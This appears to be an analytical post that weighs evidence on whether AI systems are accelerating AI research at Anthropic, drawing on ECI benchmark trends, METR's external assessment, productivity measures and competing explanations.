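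The usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up is the new training method. Nobody has a good case that AI caused it by doing research, because coding agents were still too weak.

Progress may have sped up again more recently. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it, so both were about six points above the line, at the top of the interval. If the old trend still held, only about one new record in twenty should score above the interval.

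The apparent speedup in progress depends on which earlier model is used as the starting point. The table compares four starting points, each an earlier record-holder, using a straight line from that model to Fable 5.2.

| Starting point | ECI | Points gained by November 2026 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 37 | 17 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 21 | 21 |
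| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 12 | 28 |

All four lines end at the same model, but the slope in the first row is only a fifth higher than Epoch's 14 points a year, while the slope in the last row is twice Epoch's figure. The slope of a shorter line depends more on a single score, which could easily be a few points off.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had run into this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It reported in the model's system card that its own version of the index, the AECI, had begun to rise more steeply. The size of the change depended heavily on the choice of breakpoint date, and Anthropic attributed the gains to its human researchers, not to help from AI.

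Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two charts that seem to disagree about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's AECI chart shows about six months of progress in 2.2 months, while Naam's chart, in ECI units, shows the model on trend. A reader of the post pointed out that both charts use the same Anthropic data. Naam's chart only converts the scores so that they can be compared with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos Preview was therefore a jump relative to Anthropic's previous pace but on trend for the industry.

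The jump was small even by Anthropic's standards. Six months of progress in 2.2 months puts the model just under four months ahead of its trend. AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate discontinuity, which is about thirty times as much.

Size may explain much of Mythos Preview's gain. The model reportedly belonged to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus series, and the next model wouldn't get a similar gain from size unless it were larger still. Later public scores fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month as Mythos Preview, scored only one ECI point more than Opus 4.6 had ten weeks earlier, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the industry trend in June.

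The public record was therefore reasonably read as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this claim was valid but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in AECI growth from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders learned those models' scores from METR.

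### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at the question so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

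METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

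The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty within one method. The choice of method matters more at the low end, since at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR suggests that the estimate may drop to 1.4 either because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Public scores give a rough check on the main estimate. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 20 points, or 13 a year. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2, it rose by 27 points, or 24 a year. The second rate is again about 1.9 times the first, though each rate is calculated from only two models.

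METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which makes the progress multiplier from AI alone about 1.7. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

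Readers have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can compare the overall pace with public scores, but they can't check the 80% figure.

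METR's judgement is worth taking seriously partly because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz reports that the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so researchers would have to find them perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need compute for experiments, which doesn't grow just because they work faster. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Cotra works at METR but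 took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, which is close to tenfold. A tenfold gain for doubled progress also falls between the two earlier conversions, which were 40-fold on Anthropic's figures and 5.6-fold on Greenblatt's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation has several adjustable assumptions and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

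### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, reaching it requires that the company observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause.

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

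METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR would have preferred the public report to say "roughly two". That seems fair, because an estimate of 1.97 with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to justify saying "below two".

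On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says this model probably hasn't met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing is based on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects of future models. The filing is evidence of what a well-informed company expects, but it isn't a measurement of a doubling.

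### Measures of research productivity

In June 2026, Anthropic published some of its internal data in *When AI builds itself*. The best-known figure is that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's products and systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

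Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase total output. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work can partly substitute for each other, the simplest standard formula gives an increase by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. According to METR's version of the note, other standard formulas also give a factor of more than two, as long as the new code is as good as the old.

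Others at METR disagree, and the argument's weak point is the value of the extra code. If a project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double what an engineer finishes, so the engineer would need only twice as much code. Kwa can treat the eightfold rise in code as a sign that the proportions aren't fixed, but it might also mean that code has become so easy to generate that people produce a lot they don't need. With fixed proportions, three-quarters of it would be surplus. One critic of the note describes a similar pattern, in which agents let a team try many more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

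Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Anthropic also reports tests of research skill. Each new model receives the same code for training a small AI model and has to make the code run faster.

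| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to real training runs, but the comparison with people is informative. For the open-ended tasks, another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded.

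The test in the last row comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second model, which could see how the session turned out, chose between that suggestion and the researcher's own choice. Using only moments when researchers had chosen poorly favours the tested models. Their suggestions won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well.

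In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

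None of these results translates directly into faster research, because people still do the rest of the work and have to notice when an agent has failed. The success rate on coding tasks also depends on which tasks staff choose to hand over. It can rise when staff learn which tasks suit an agent, or fall when they start trusting it with harder ones.

Experiments would give better evidence on productivity, but they have become difficult to run. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%). In February 2026, METR reported on an attempt to update the result. It thought AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but it couldn't say by how much, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

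Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, participants reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. The same month, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, because METR considered the survey little evidence about the level of risk.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

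The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in a late-2026 comment on METR's findings, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credits coding agents with that speedup. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by a similar factor, but only in late 2025.

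This would explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more at the start. It would also mean that METR compares the past year with a period when Anthropic was behind on an important method, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

If the explanation were complete, OpenAI's pace shouldn't have changed recently. On ECI, OpenAI gained about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and about 19 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence of a second speed-up at a company that had adopted the method early, but it is weak. More than half of the increase in pace would disappear if the latest score were three points too high.

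A mixture of steady trends can also look like an acceleration. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. The record ECI score could likewise start to rise faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But this can't explain METR's main result, which compares Anthropic only with itself.

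Compute for experiments is a more serious rival. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

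If only labour had increased, doubling software progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and compute had grown together, twice as much of each would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the doubling in progress. Multiplying that 55% by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The argument assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute in this way. If the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration, and whether to count it is a question of definition. The distinction matters for policy because limits on experimental compute would slow the process only if it depends on those chips.

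### A rising rate, a break or a step

None of this is a step as AI Impacts defines the term. The largest jumps in the record came with the first reasoning models and with Mythos Preview, and each equaled less than a year of progress at the earlier rate.

Two breaks in slope describe the data better, one around 2024 for OpenAI and the industry record, and one in late 2025 for Anthropic. The rate could also be rising continuously, as it would under a strengthening feedback loop, but the scores are too noisy to distinguish the two patterns with only a year of data since the second break.

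Scores over the next year should help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the best score is 174 in November 2026. By November 2027 it would reach about 188 at the industry's old rate of 14 points a year, 198 at Anthropic's recent rate of 24, and 209 if that rate doubled again over the year. Gaps of about ten points would be visible despite the usual uncertainty of a few points per model.

A result near 198 wouldn't settle the cause. It would be consistent with Anthropic having caught up on reinforcement learning and then continued at a steady pace. But AI's contribution could also be growing, since by Cotra's reasoning it has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed as the remaining ideas get harder to find. A result near 209 would favour a feedback loop, unless experimental compute had also grown much faster. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the kind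 of internal data that METR saw and couldn't publish.
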